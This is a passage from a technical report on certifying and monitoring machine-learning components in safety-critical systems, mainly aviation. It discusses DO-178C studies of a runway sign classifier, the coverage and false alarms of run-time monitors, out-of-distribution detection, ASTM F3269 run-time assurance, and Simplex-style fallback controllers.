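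In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to formally approve its first AI applications by the end of that year. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such functions with confidence. It recommends new standards and certification processes for AI.

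### Certification studies at levels D and C

Researchers have also examined whether a vision network could meet DO-178C, the existing standard for aviation software, which has more objectives at higher assurance levels. The standard distinguishes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, from low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from.

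*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) treats a trained network as a set of low-level requirements, because its arithmetic specifies exactly what the code must calculate. Nobody can trace individual weights to a written requirement, which would normally be a serious obstacle, but the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at level D. Developers still have to write and review the high-level requirements, test the software under normal and abnormal conditions, and confirm that every requirement has a test, all of which is possible with a network.

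The argument succeeds because level D requires little evidence about the software's internal design. The argument also depends on how developers classify the weights. DO-178C has a category for data files that change a program's behaviour, and developers must verify all the behaviour such a file produces. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, so they do not use that category. A regulator who put the weights in that category could reach a different conclusion about level D.

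In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, the same three researchers applied their method to a hypothetical runway sign classifier. The same network would be at level D if it read signs aloud to the pilot, C if it warned the crew and braked automatically, and B or A if it guided an autonomous aircraft.

They built the level D version as a single channel. They used 500 labelled flight-simulator images from four airports, keeping 30% of the images for testing. They also labelled about 50 real frames from sources such as online cockpit videos. The network had to detect at least 95% of the signs correctly, a figure they chose arbitrarily. It initially did worse on the test images than on those used to tune it, mostly because some conditions had too few training images and some labels were inaccurate. After corrections and retraining, it scored above 99% on the simulated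 and real images combined.

Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a developer following their method can meet all the level D objectives. They assessed compliance themselves, ran the network on a personal computer and left out the steps that need aircraft hardware. The real images provide very little statistical evidence, since even 50 independent images with no errors would only support a claim that the error rate is below about 6% per image. The researchers acknowledge that they wanted to demonstrate the concept rather than test exhaustively. Their study shows how a developer could satisfy the standard at level D, but not that the classifier is reliable.

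*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) then attempted the level C version, which can brake the aircraft. The single channel had to be replaced with two different networks and a monitor that blocks the output when they disagree. The paper assigns level D to each network and claims level C for the whole system. EASA's current guidance would not allow that reduction if both networks belonged to one AI constituent.

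The images also do not match the braking task. The researchers required pictures taken 10 to 16 metres from the sign, although the classifier is supposed to recognise signs up to 75 metres away. An aircraft like Pai's, taxiing at 30 knots, needs about 20 metres to stop even if the brakes act immediately, so success on these images would not show that the system could stop the aircraft before the sign.

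Dmitriev and colleagues examine 23 objectives that level C adds or that arise from testing the model. They say they met 14 directly and covered four by testing the model instead of the final code. They justify the remaining five by the architecture, but their detailed analysis supports this for only four, including tracing the low-level requirements and measuring how fully the tests cover the code. The fifth concerns how parts of the software exchange data and control, and for this they propose a conventional analysis but did not carry it out. With a single network, they would have had no justification for the other four.

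## Adding a monitor that can reject the output

A single channel passes on every error its learned component makes. The simplest protection is a monitor that can reject the component's output. Aviation engineers call this an active-monitor parallel design, and software engineers usually call it doer/checker or monitor/actuator.

Suppose a neural network steers a taxiing aircraft. Several times a second, it calculates a steering angle from camera images. The monitor reads that angle and the aircraft's speed, then calculates the largest steering angle that is safe at that speed. If the network's angle is within that limit, it goes to the steering actuator. Otherwise, the monitor rejects it.

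Fenn and colleagues describe two ways a monitor can reject an output. It can disconnect the output, so nothing reaches the actuator, or mark the output as invalid and leave the receiving components to respond. Marking works only if every receiving component checks the mark and can do something safe without the value.

The monitor turns an erroneous output into a loss of function, so the pattern suits functions whose loss is less dangerous than a wrong output. A function that must be fail-operational also needs a fallback. The monitor also makes the function less available, because it sometimes rejects correct outputs and can break down. A monitor that breaks down by accepting everything is more dangerous, since the fault may go unnoticed until the network makes an error.

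### Where the monitor gets its information

| What the monitor reads | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The component's inputs | Blank, very dark or otherwise abnormal images | Errors on images that look ordinary |
| The component's outputs | Impossible or inconsistent results, such as a runway that jumps sideways between images | Plausible wrong answers, such as "no sign" when there is one |
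| Inputs and outputs together | Outputs that conflict with the inputs, such as a sharp turn at high speed | Errors that break none of the relationships the monitor can calculate |
| An independent sensor | Conditions outside the operational design domain, such as fog | Errors in conditions inside the domain |

Before there is an output to check, an input monitor has to predict whether the component will fail. Fenn and colleagues note that this requires a good enough model of how the component turns inputs into outputs. Engineers can derive such a model from a conventional function's specification, but they would have to test a network to find where it performs badly.

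An output monitor avoids this problem but needs criteria for a safe output. If the monitor has no access to the inputs, those criteria can only be general, because a sharp turn may be correct at one junction and dangerous at the next. The monitor may also compare values from different moments if a network on fast specialised hardware delivers its output earlier than the monitor is designed to receive it.

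A monitor that reads both inputs and outputs can make more specific checks, but it is more complicated and harder to verify. Run-time assurance generally uses this kind of monitor.

An independent sensor is not affected by a dirty camera lens. A visibility sensor, for example, could show that fog has taken the aircraft outside the conditions for which the network was designed. This helps only if engineers have established which conditions degrade the network, with the rigour that the monitor's own level requires. Jha and colleagues objected in 2020 that the main function will always have better sensors and more computing power than its monitor. They proposed that the monitor build its own model of the surroundings from the main function's inputs. This would give the monitor richer information, but a blinded camera would then affect both.

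### Where the monitor's boundary falls

Conventional software usually crops a camera image, resizes it and adjusts its brightness before the network receives it. A monitor that receives the same prepared image can miss faults in this software. For example, if a bug makes the software deliver the same old image repeatedly, the network and the monitor both process a clear picture of a taxiway that the aircraft has already left, and the monitor accepts the network's output.

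The monitor can be no more trustworthy than the software that supplies its inputs, which therefore needs the same assurance level as the monitor. Fenn and colleagues note that if designers put the network, its pre-processing and the monitor inside one boundary, all three need the same level. Designers would then have to either lower the monitor to the network's level, which defeats its purpose, or raise the network to the monitor's level, which the monitor was meant to make unnecessary.

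Designers can instead draw the boundary around the trained model alone and develop the shared pre-processing to the monitor's level. This is feasible for conventional software but adds cost, so a cheaper option is to split the pre-processing. A small input-assurance function, developed to the monitor's level, performs the checks that safety depends on, such as rejecting missing or stale images. Routine scaling for the network stays at the lower level.

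Under EASA's current limit, the input-assurance function would also have to lie outside the AI constituent if it needed level A or B.

### How many errors the monitor has to catch

The monitor's detection coverage is the share of the component's errors that it rejects. The rate of errors that get past it is

undetected error rate = error rate × (1 − coverage).

If a component makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours and the target is one per ten million hours, the monitor can miss at most one error in 10,000, so its coverage must be at least 99.99%.

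To show with 95% confidence that the monitor's coverage is at least c, developers need to test it on about 3/(1 − c) independent errors, and it must detect all of them. The calculation is the same as for failure-free hours, with the miss rate in place of the failure rate.

| Severity of the failure condition | Target rate per hour | Coverage needed | Errors needed for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
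| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 99% | 300 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 99.99% | 30,000 |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 99.9999% | 3 million |

Waiting for these errors to occur naturally saves no time. At one error per 1,000 hours, 30,000 errors take 30 million hours, as long as the failure-free testing a single channel would need to meet the same target. A monitor makes the demonstration easier only if developers can produce errors faster than normal operation does, or if they can prove by analysis that the monitor catches them.

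Simulation and replayed recordings can produce errors quickly, but like test hours, the errors must be representative and independent. A monitor that catches 30,000 errors caused by fog may still miss one caused by low sun. If a network misses the same sign in 12 successive images, those misses count as one error.

Coverage can also change when the monitor stays the same. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot arm that places a cube in a tray. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged from the final picture whether the robot had succeeded. The researchers focused on failures in which the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor.

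They then refitted the robot's controller to successful attempts, using the simulator rather than the monitor to identify them. Success rose from 66.8% with the untrained controller to 97.0% with the refitted one, and undetected failures of this kind fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts. But the monitor missed 50.0% of the remaining failures, up from 31.1%, because the refitted controller left a larger share of cubes hanging just below the tray's rim, where the camera could not see the gap beneath them. In a separate test, the monitor accepted 148 of 160 cubes held below the rim and none of the 160 held above it.

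A designer who combined the improved controller's failure rate with the old miss rate would have predicted undetected failures in about 0.5% of attempts, when the actual rate was 0.9%. Developers therefore need to measure coverage again whenever they retrain the component, even if it improves. Part of the increase came from the refitting method, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other systems.

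### False alarms

A monitor that rejects everything has perfect coverage, so coverage means little without the false alarm rate. A monitor that judges one output per second and wrongly rejects one correct output in 1,000 interrupts the function 3.6 times an hour. In the 1,000 hours in which the component makes one dangerous error, the monitor raises about 3,600 false alarms. For false alarms to be as rare as dangerous errors, the monitor could wrongly reject only one correct output in 3.6 million.

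The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what happens when the function stops. If losing the function is a major failure condition, false alarms count towards a limit of one loss per 100,000 hours. If a pilot can easily take over, the limit is less strict, although a pilot who receives several false alarms an hour will probably stop trusting the system.

Designers can reduce false alarms by acting only after several rejections in a row. The benefit is limited because successive images are similar and often trigger the same false alarm. Waiting for repeated rejections also delays the response, and Pai's braking system has little more than a second to find a sign.

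A correct alarm is useful only if a person or system can act on it. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated monitors for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. It compared responses to alarms across 1,562 episodes and 128,340 alternative continuations of those episodes. Some monitors that scored well on detection and timing did more harm than good once the comparison accounted for false alarms, the rarity of failures and the drawbacks of intervening.

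### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Many monitors for learned components check for out-of-distribution inputs. A simple detector compares an image's properties, such as brightness, with those of the training images. Other detectors use the network itself. They may measure how far its internal features for the image are from those for the training images, or treat its low confidence as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

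Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither an input's distance from the training data in feature space nor the network's uncertainty measures whether the input is out of distribution. A blurred photograph of a familiar object can leave a network uncertain, while an unfamiliar object that resembles a known one can produce a confident answer. They find that larger models, more data and training on examples of unfamiliar inputs do not remove the problem.

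Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a network that never learned a particular traffic sign because of how its developers tuned the training. If the training images included that sign, the detector would not reject it. A network may also handle an unfamiliar image correctly, and rejecting that image only reduces availability.

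Fenn and colleagues point out that many of these detectors are learned, which makes the safety argument circular. The designer added a monitor because nobody could show that a learned component was correct, and now has to show that a learned monitor is correct. Under the current limits in aviation, a level C component in a level A function must also be accompanied by a level A member, and a learned monitor cannot fill that role. Two level C members could protect against a hazardous condition, but a monitor that uses the network's internal features would have difficulty meeting the independence requirement.

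A learned monitor can be easier to review if its rules are readable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) builds one from fuzzy rules, in which a condition can be true to a degree. Engineers could check these rules for mistakes, but they would still have to test the rules' coverage because the rules come from data.

### A runway detector with three monitors

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three kinds of monitor on a network that draws a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on synthetic images from a public dataset, using only the 64% of its 12,212 training images that met their definition of the operational design domain.

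The three monitors worked in sequence:

- The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against six fixed ranges, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and a roll of no more than 10 degrees. In service, this information would come from satellite navigation and inertial sensors.
- The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the image is) and amount of edges. It rejected images with values at the extremes of the training data.
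- The model-scope monitor examined values from the network's last layer before the output. It rejected a detection if those values fell outside the ranges recorded for correct detections in training.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that did not appear in the training data. The researchers counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or placed the box too inaccurately. They judged the monitors with three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas, 2022): safety gain (errors caught), residual hazard (errors accepted) and availability cost (correct outputs rejected). The first three columns of results below are percentages of all images, and the last can be calculated from them.

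| Monitors used | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| Domain and model-scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

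Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they also rejected 31% of all images despite correct output from the network. The monitors caught errors in 9.7% of all images, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught errors in about 8.2%. The network's output was therefore only slightly more likely to be correct for an image that passed all three monitors than for an unchecked image.

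The figures make the domain monitor look somewhat worse than it is. Every image it rejected lay outside the specified landing conditions, so those rejections were correct even when the network was right. An aircraft on a normal approach would also produce fewer out-of-domain images than the test set contained. Among the images inside the domain, the other two monitors caught about a third of the errors and wrongly rejected about a fifth of all images.

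Dario and colleagues also corrupted the test images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness, each at several strengths. The out-of-distribution monitor caught every error under moderate defocus blur, but only because it rejected every image. Under a moderate blur resembling frosted glass, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors. The model-scope monitor did worst under the strongest noise, where it caught 6% of the errors. It relies on values from inside the network, which the noise had also disturbed.

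The researchers conclude that such monitors reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use. However, their detector was far from ready for service, with errors on one image in five, and they chose simple monitors to illustrate each kind. A better detector and better monitors would probably improve the results, but the coverage achieved is a long way from 99%.

### Monitors aimed at the network's own errors

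A monitor can also learn to predict the detector's errors directly. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor that predicts when a detector has missed a person. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model. They trained it to make the two sets of features agree when the detector has found everyone in the image, and it rejects the image when the features disagree.

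The researchers set the monitor to reject about 5% of the images that the detector handled correctly. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people in all the images and 84.5% of those in the images the monitor accepted. Three conventional out-of-distribution methods raised the detection rate only to about 65%, which supports the criticism that they measure the wrong thing.

The advantage nearly disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of image. Across six kinds, the detector found an average of 34.2% of the people in accepted images, compared with 32.8% for the best of the three conventional methods. Most of the six kinds were artworks, such as sketches, paintings and tattoos, which matter little for driving. In rain, snow and fog, the detector found 71.4% of the people, about three percentage points more than with the conventional methods. The monitor often accepted images in which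 the detector had missed people, although Zimmermann and colleagues expect it to flag images that are unfamiliar to either model.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that uses geometry instead. A network locates the four corners of a runway in an image and estimates the uncertainty of each location. Conventional software then finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the corners, and calculates where the corners should appear from that position and attitude. The monitor rejects the result if the calculated and located corners differ by too much for the estimated uncertainties. Satellite navigation receivers use a similar method to detect a faulty satellite signal.

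The check works because the image provides more information than the calculation needs. Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and attitude together have only six unknowns. When the researchers simulated an error that placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, the check clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones.

An error that moves all the corners consistently can pass the check, because the wrong corners then fit a possible but false aircraft position. This might happen if the network detected a parallel runway of the same shape. The check also depends on the network's own uncertainty estimates, and it becomes less sensitive when they are too high. Valentin and colleagues simulated only one kind of error, so their result does not show what fraction of the network's errors in service the check would catch.

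### Which levels a simple rule can serve

Engineers can write a rule-based monitor as conventional software and develop it to any assurance level, including DAL A. The level of function it can protect depends on how it is built and how many dangerous errors its rule catches. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki list five versions in their catalogue for industrial systems.

| Version | SIL range | Faults covered |
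|---|---|---|
| Checker on the same processor core | 1–2 | Systematic |
| Checker on another core | 1–2 | Random hardware |
| Checker on another type of core, with separate power and clock | 1–2 | Both |
| Checker developed to the function's full SIL, with separate power and clock | 3 | Random hardware |
| Two checkers on different types of core that also check each other | 3–4 | Both |

The two checkers in the last version protect against a monitor that breaks down unnoticed. The catalogue lists functions without any protection only up to SIL 1, because under IEC 61508 a system should detect its own faults from SIL 2 upwards. The SIL ranges do not show whether a checker detects enough faults.

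In aviation, a level A monitor can support a level C component in a level A function, subject to the limits on assurance credit. Fenn and colleagues add that the monitor must correctly detect all the component's failure conditions in all operating conditions, and that no failure of the component may cause the monitor to fail. Designers can isolate the monitor to protect it from the component's failures, but it is unclear whether they can build one that detects all the failure conditions of a learned component.

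The first condition can be met when the safety requirement is itself a simple rule. If the steering angle must never exceed a limit for the current speed, a monitor that enforces the limit catches every violation, provided it works correctly and receives the right speed. Engineers can verify this by analysis, so they do not need 30,000 test errors. Such a monitor can be used at the highest levels, but it does not catch a gentle turn onto the wrong taxiway.

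Perception is harder to monitor because the monitor would need the right answer. If the network wrongly reports that there is no sign, the monitor has to detect the sign to reject that report, which is the network's own task. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes writing formal rules for learned perception as an open challenge. It proposes rules about embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent an image, but warns that the distances between embeddings may not match the distinctions a monitor needs to make.

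Rule-based monitors can still check a perception component's operating conditions and the geometry of its output. But each step up in severity, from minor to catastrophic, requires a hundredfold reduction in the error rate, and a monitor that catches half the errors only halves that rate. A monitor justifies using the component in a function one severity level higher only if designers can demonstrate that the monitor catches at least 99% of errors.

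For some perception tasks, a monitor can check the output against independent information. No Entry signs stand in fixed places, so a conventional monitor could use an airport map and satellite navigation to work out whether one should be ahead. It would need an accurate map and position, but it would not have to recognise anything in an image. Pedestrians and vehicles move, so a monitor cannot use a map to check for them in the same way.

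## Switching to a backup or safe controller

If a function has to continue after its learned component stops or a monitor rejects the output, another component must take over. The simplest arrangement is the backup parallel design, in which a second function is ready to replace the main one. The main function has to detect that it has stopped or gone wrong, suspend itself and alert the backup.

Switching to a backup protects well against a network that stops producing output. Suppose an aircraft's steering network stops once in 1,000 hours and the backup fails to take over once in 10,000 attempts. The aircraft then loses its steering once in ten million hours, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. But the backup does not help with errors that the network fails to report. If the network also issues one dangerous command per 1,000 hours and detects nine in ten of them, one dangerous command per 10,000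 hours still reaches the controls, even with a perfect backup.

Fenn and colleagues know of little evidence that learned components can diagnose themselves, even when the component includes the conventional software around the network. ARP4754A lets designers develop the main function to development assurance level A and an independent backup to level C. Fenn and colleagues reverse this usual allocation when the main function is learned, so the backup would need level A and the network level C.

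Designers also have to decide how capable the backup should be. It may perform the function as well as the network, or only well enough to return the aircraft safely. A limited backup can be enough if the network rarely fails. If control switches to the backup several times per flight, the aircraft spends much of its time restricted to what the backup can do. A backup that almost never runs can break down without anyone noticing.

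### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

Designers can use a monitor to detect errors. When the monitor detects that the network is behaving incorrectly or the vehicle is approaching danger, a switch selects the fallback. The monitor, switch and fallback form a wrapper around the network. If all three have a higher assurance level than the network, the arrangement is called run-time assurance.

The idea of switching to a backup controller comes from the Simplex architecture, which pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple, safe one. The monitor only has to establish whether the safe controller could still recover from the present state, not whether the complex controller's commands are good. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) credits the architecture to Lui Sha, one of the paper's co-authors. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*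 (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025), engineers first used Simplex to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running.

ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned this into guidance for unmanned aircraft in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017). The second edition, F3269-21, is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which ASTM lists as the active version. ASTM still wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft but says it may also suit piloted aircraft and ground systems. A person can serve as either the untrusted function or the fallback.

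The wrapper in F3269-21 has four parts:

- The input manager checks incoming data for range, timing and consistency, and passes on only data that the other parts can trust.
- The safety monitor evaluates the untrusted function's output, the behaviour of the whole vehicle, or both.
- The switch passes on exactly one source of commands at any time.
- The recovery function, which is the fallback, uses only trusted data and keeps the vehicle within its safe limits.

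ASTM does not fix an assurance level for these parts. Designers take it from the safety assessment of the vehicle.

The 2021 edition also lets developers upgrade the untrusted function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. This is a large advantage for learned components, because retraining the network doesn't change the assured parts of the wrapper. Developers may still have to measure the monitor's coverage again.

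ASTM defines the conditions in which the wrapper works as a set of operating states. Let F₁, F₂ and so on be the sets of states from which each fallback can keep the vehicle safe, and let M₁, M₂ and so on be the sets of states in which each monitor can detect misbehaviour. The system's coverage is

D = (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

Designers must ensure that the vehicle operates only in states where at least one monitor and at least one fallback work. Suppose engineers have demonstrated a braking fallback on dry taxiways, and the monitor needs good satellite reception. The vehicle may then operate only on dry taxiways with good reception. A second positioning system would allow it to operate on dry taxiways with poor reception too, but not on icy taxiways, because no fallback covers them.

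### When to switch

The monitor must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the vehicle safe. ASTM therefore distinguishes two limits. The monitor switches when the vehicle crosses the inner limit. The outer limit is the boundary of safe operation, and the wrapper has failed if the vehicle crosses it. The gap between the limits must be wide enough for the fallback to take effect.

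Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s². It takes 0.3 seconds to switch over and begin braking, and the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds. The car needs

- 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to brake,
- 20 × 0.3 = 6 metres while the system switches, and
- 20 × 0.1 = 2 metres because the car may pass the limit just after a check.

The monitor must therefore switch at 48 metres or more from the obstacle. If the distance sensor can read up to two metres too high, the limit rises to 50 metres.

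The car needs 48 metres to stop if it holds a steady speed until the brakes act. If the faulty network accelerates at 3 m/s² during those 0.4 seconds, the car reaches 21.2 m/s and needs about 53 metres. The monitor therefore has to allow for the worst command that the network could issue before the fallback takes control.

Each cautious assumption reduces performance. On a wet road, the fallback might brake at only 3 m/s², which raises the limit at 20 m/s from 48 to about 75 metres. If the car's sensors detect obstacles reliably only up to 48 metres, a designer who assumes the road is always wet must cap the speed at about 16 m/s. A limit that varies with the measured grip would avoid this speed cap on dry roads. ASTM permits such limits, but warns that they may be imprecise and need an additional margin.

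The monitor can also be too cautious about other road users, because its calculation treats whatever is ahead as stationary. A car following 30 metres behind another at the same speed would trigger the fallback, although it may be in no danger. A less cautious rule could account for the other car's speed, but its safety would then depend on measuring that speed accurately and on an assumption about how hard the other driver can brake.

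A car heading straight for an obstacle needs only this short calculation. For a machine with more variables, engineers have to estimate the set of states from which the fallback can recover. Nesti and colleagues describe three approaches. Control theory can give a region that lies inside the true recoverable set if the machine and the fallback are simple enough. Reachability analysis calculates which states the machine could enter next, but it may need too much computation for a small real-time system. When engineers can't write equations that cover the dangerous situations, they can set maximum speeds and minimum distances and validate these limits by experiment.

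### Conditions for a level A wrapper

Fenn and colleagues derive three conditions from aviation's existing assurance rules for a level A wrapper around a learned function:

- The learned function has at least level C, and designers take the credit for the wrapper only once.
- The wrapper correctly detects every failure condition of the learned function in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the learned function can make the monitor fail.

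Besides their doubts about complete detection, they are unsure whether a learned function can reach level C.

The requirement for level C is easier to come close to meeting in control than in perception. A small control network may have only four inputs, such as two angles and their rates of change. Testing 50 values of each takes 6.25 million runs, which a computer can finish quickly. Even a black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions, so testers of a vision network can try only a negligible share. Neither network has the traceable internal requirements that level C normally demands. The rule that designers take credit only once applies to both.

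Control and perception differ most in whether a monitor can detect every dangerous error. A steering network can go wrong in many ways, but every dangerous steering error moves the aircraft towards the edge of the taxiway. A monitor that measures the aircraft's position and speed can respond to that movement whatever its cause. The designer still has to show that the measurements are accurate and that the switching limit leaves enough room, but does not need a list of the network's errors.

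A perception error gives no such warning. When a network misses a parked vehicle, the aircraft stays on the centreline at a normal speed, and everything a control monitor measures looks correct until the collision. Designers could catch this error by adding a laser scanner and conventional software that reports any solid object ahead without having to identify it. This monitor would not help with painted markings or red lights, which have no distinctive shape.

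The switching rule can weaken the argument for perception. For example, if designers plan to switch to the fallback in low light, the monitor needs a level A definition of "too dark". But Fenn and colleagues point out that developers may define it with only the rigour required at the network's lower level.

Designers can isolate the monitor from the network for both vision and control functions if the monitor has its own memory and guaranteed computing time. The monitor also must not wait for the network's output, because it would then stop whenever the network stopped. Isolation is harder with vision networks, which use more computing power and memory than small control networks.

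### Ground collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has fitted F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which ASTM uses as its first example of run-time assurance. The untrusted function is the pilot, who may in rare cases be disoriented or unconscious. The system leaves the pilot in control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground. An autopilot then flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft's path is clear of nearby terrain.

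The system deliberately intervenes late because the aircraft has to be able to fly low over terrain. Taking over earlier would leave a larger safety margin but would interrupt pilots flying low on purpose. Engineers have since adapted the system for light aircraft and for small and large drones.

Fenn and colleagues, citing a 2011 paper by Burns and colleagues, call the evidence from this work compelling but give no figures. The system shows that a wrapper can protect an aircraft from an operator's unpredictable errors. It is weaker evidence for using a wrapper with learned perception, because the ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and the monitor needs only the aircraft's position and motion to predict an impact. ASTM's appendices also apply the pattern to a machine-learned autopilot and to neural-network flight control, but both are control functions rather than perception.

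### A Simplex system on one computer

Nesti and colleagues built two systems in which the learned controller and the safe controller share a computer. Software called a hypervisor keeps them apart by dividing the computer into two virtual machines. One runs the learned controller, and the other runs the monitor and the safe controller and connects to the motors.

The first system balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The learned controller is a small network with 769 parameters, which the researchers trained in simulation. Let x be a list of the two angles and their speeds, measured from the upright position. The researchers calculated a matrix P such that the safe controller should recover the pendulum from any state in which

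xᵀPx < 1.

The quantity on the left is near 0 when the pendulum is almost still and upright, and approaches 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The monitor calculates this value every 2 milliseconds and switches to the safe controller when the value reaches 1. It returns control to the network only after the value falls below 0.1. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the safe controller brought it back.

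Nesti and colleagues checked the recoverable region by simulating states on its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The safe controller recovered from all of them, though the researchers acknowledge that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee. Their monitor checks only the current state, but a bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. A strict design would therefore also predict the next state. They omitted the prediction because computing time was short and the estimated region was conservative, and they never saw this failure in their experiments.

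The controllers issue a command every 4 milliseconds. The longest delay in 10,000 measurements, including the network's calculation and the communication between the virtual machines, was 3.976 milliseconds. Because these measurements don't prove that longer delays are impossible, the monitor also switches when no new command arrives from the network in time.

The second system is a wheeled rover that drives along a corridor about two metres wide. Its safe controller uses only a laser scanner, which measures distances ten times a second. As the rover gets closer to an object, the safe controller limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stops it. A person must approve a restart. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe controller issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's maximum speed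 to 2 m/s. The safe controller reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover completed its course without a collision.

The rover also illustrates the trade-off between caution and false stops. The researchers validated the forward stopping distances at about 3 m/s, the rover's maximum speed. They deliberately used smaller distances at the sides, because cautious ones would have caused many false stops in a narrow corridor. They justify this choice partly by the network's normal speed limit of 1 m/s. However, a level A wrapper could not rely on that limit, because it is part of the untrusted controller and the simulated attack removed it.

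Nesti and colleagues show that the pattern works on real hardware, but they report individual runs rather than a failure rate. Both systems also have an easy safety task, because neither monitor has to check what a camera has recognised. The pendulum's sensors measure its state directly, and the rover only has to avoid solid objects.

### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

Designers of run-time assurance normally keep learned outputs out of the monitor, which can make the monitor crude. For example, Perception Simplex adds a conventional obstacle detector, based on a laser scanner, to a learned driving system. If the learned system misses an obstacle, the detector triggers an emergency stop. But the detector has no information about lanes, so it may also stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane.

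The detector comes with a mathematical guarantee. It will detect an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the scanner and the software. Distant obstacles have to be taller. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.1 metres, for example, the guarantee at 48 metres would cover only obstacles at least 0.58 metres tall. The distance at which the detector is certain to find the smallest relevant obstacle therefore sets a maximum safe speed.

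Bansal and colleagues extend this design by having the safety layer send feedback to the learned planner. When the planner proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends it the violated constraint and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan only if it passes the same check, and otherwise brakes. The proof is short because every action either passes the check or is the braking action. The car is therefore safe if the check never accepts an unsafe action and the car always stays in states from which it can brake safely.

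In the other direction, the safety layer receives the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. It still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane. Bansal and colleagues prove which learned outputs the safety layer can use without losing its protection against missed obstacles:

- It can use outputs from functions that neither feed the learned obstacle detector nor depend on it. They put lane detection in this group.
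- It cannot use outputs from functions that feed the obstacle detector, because one fault could then mislead both the detector and the safety layer.
- They exclude outputs that depend on the obstacle detector, because these would create a feedback loop that their model does not cover.

The guarantee assumes that lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is already unsafe, for instance because it may drift into oncoming traffic, and that Perception Simplex offers no guarantee in that case either. But the new design adds a way to crash. If the learned system misses an obstacle straight ahead and also misplaces the car's lane boundary, the safety layer may treat that obstacle as being in the next lane.

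The paper's formulas give the size of the effect. Suppose both learned functions have failed. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault alone leads to a system failure, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle leads to one without a safety layer, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer.

| Design | Probability of system failure | With f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8, f₃ = 0.5 |
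|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.9 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.5 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.7 |

The values in the last column are only illustrative. How much this matters depends on how often both functions fail together. In the tested system, one end-to-end network produces both obstacle detections and lane estimates from the same camera and laser data, so a dirty lens or a gap in the training data could affect both. The independence in the proof means only that neither output feeds the other, which is much weaker than the independence designers need for assurance credit in aviation.

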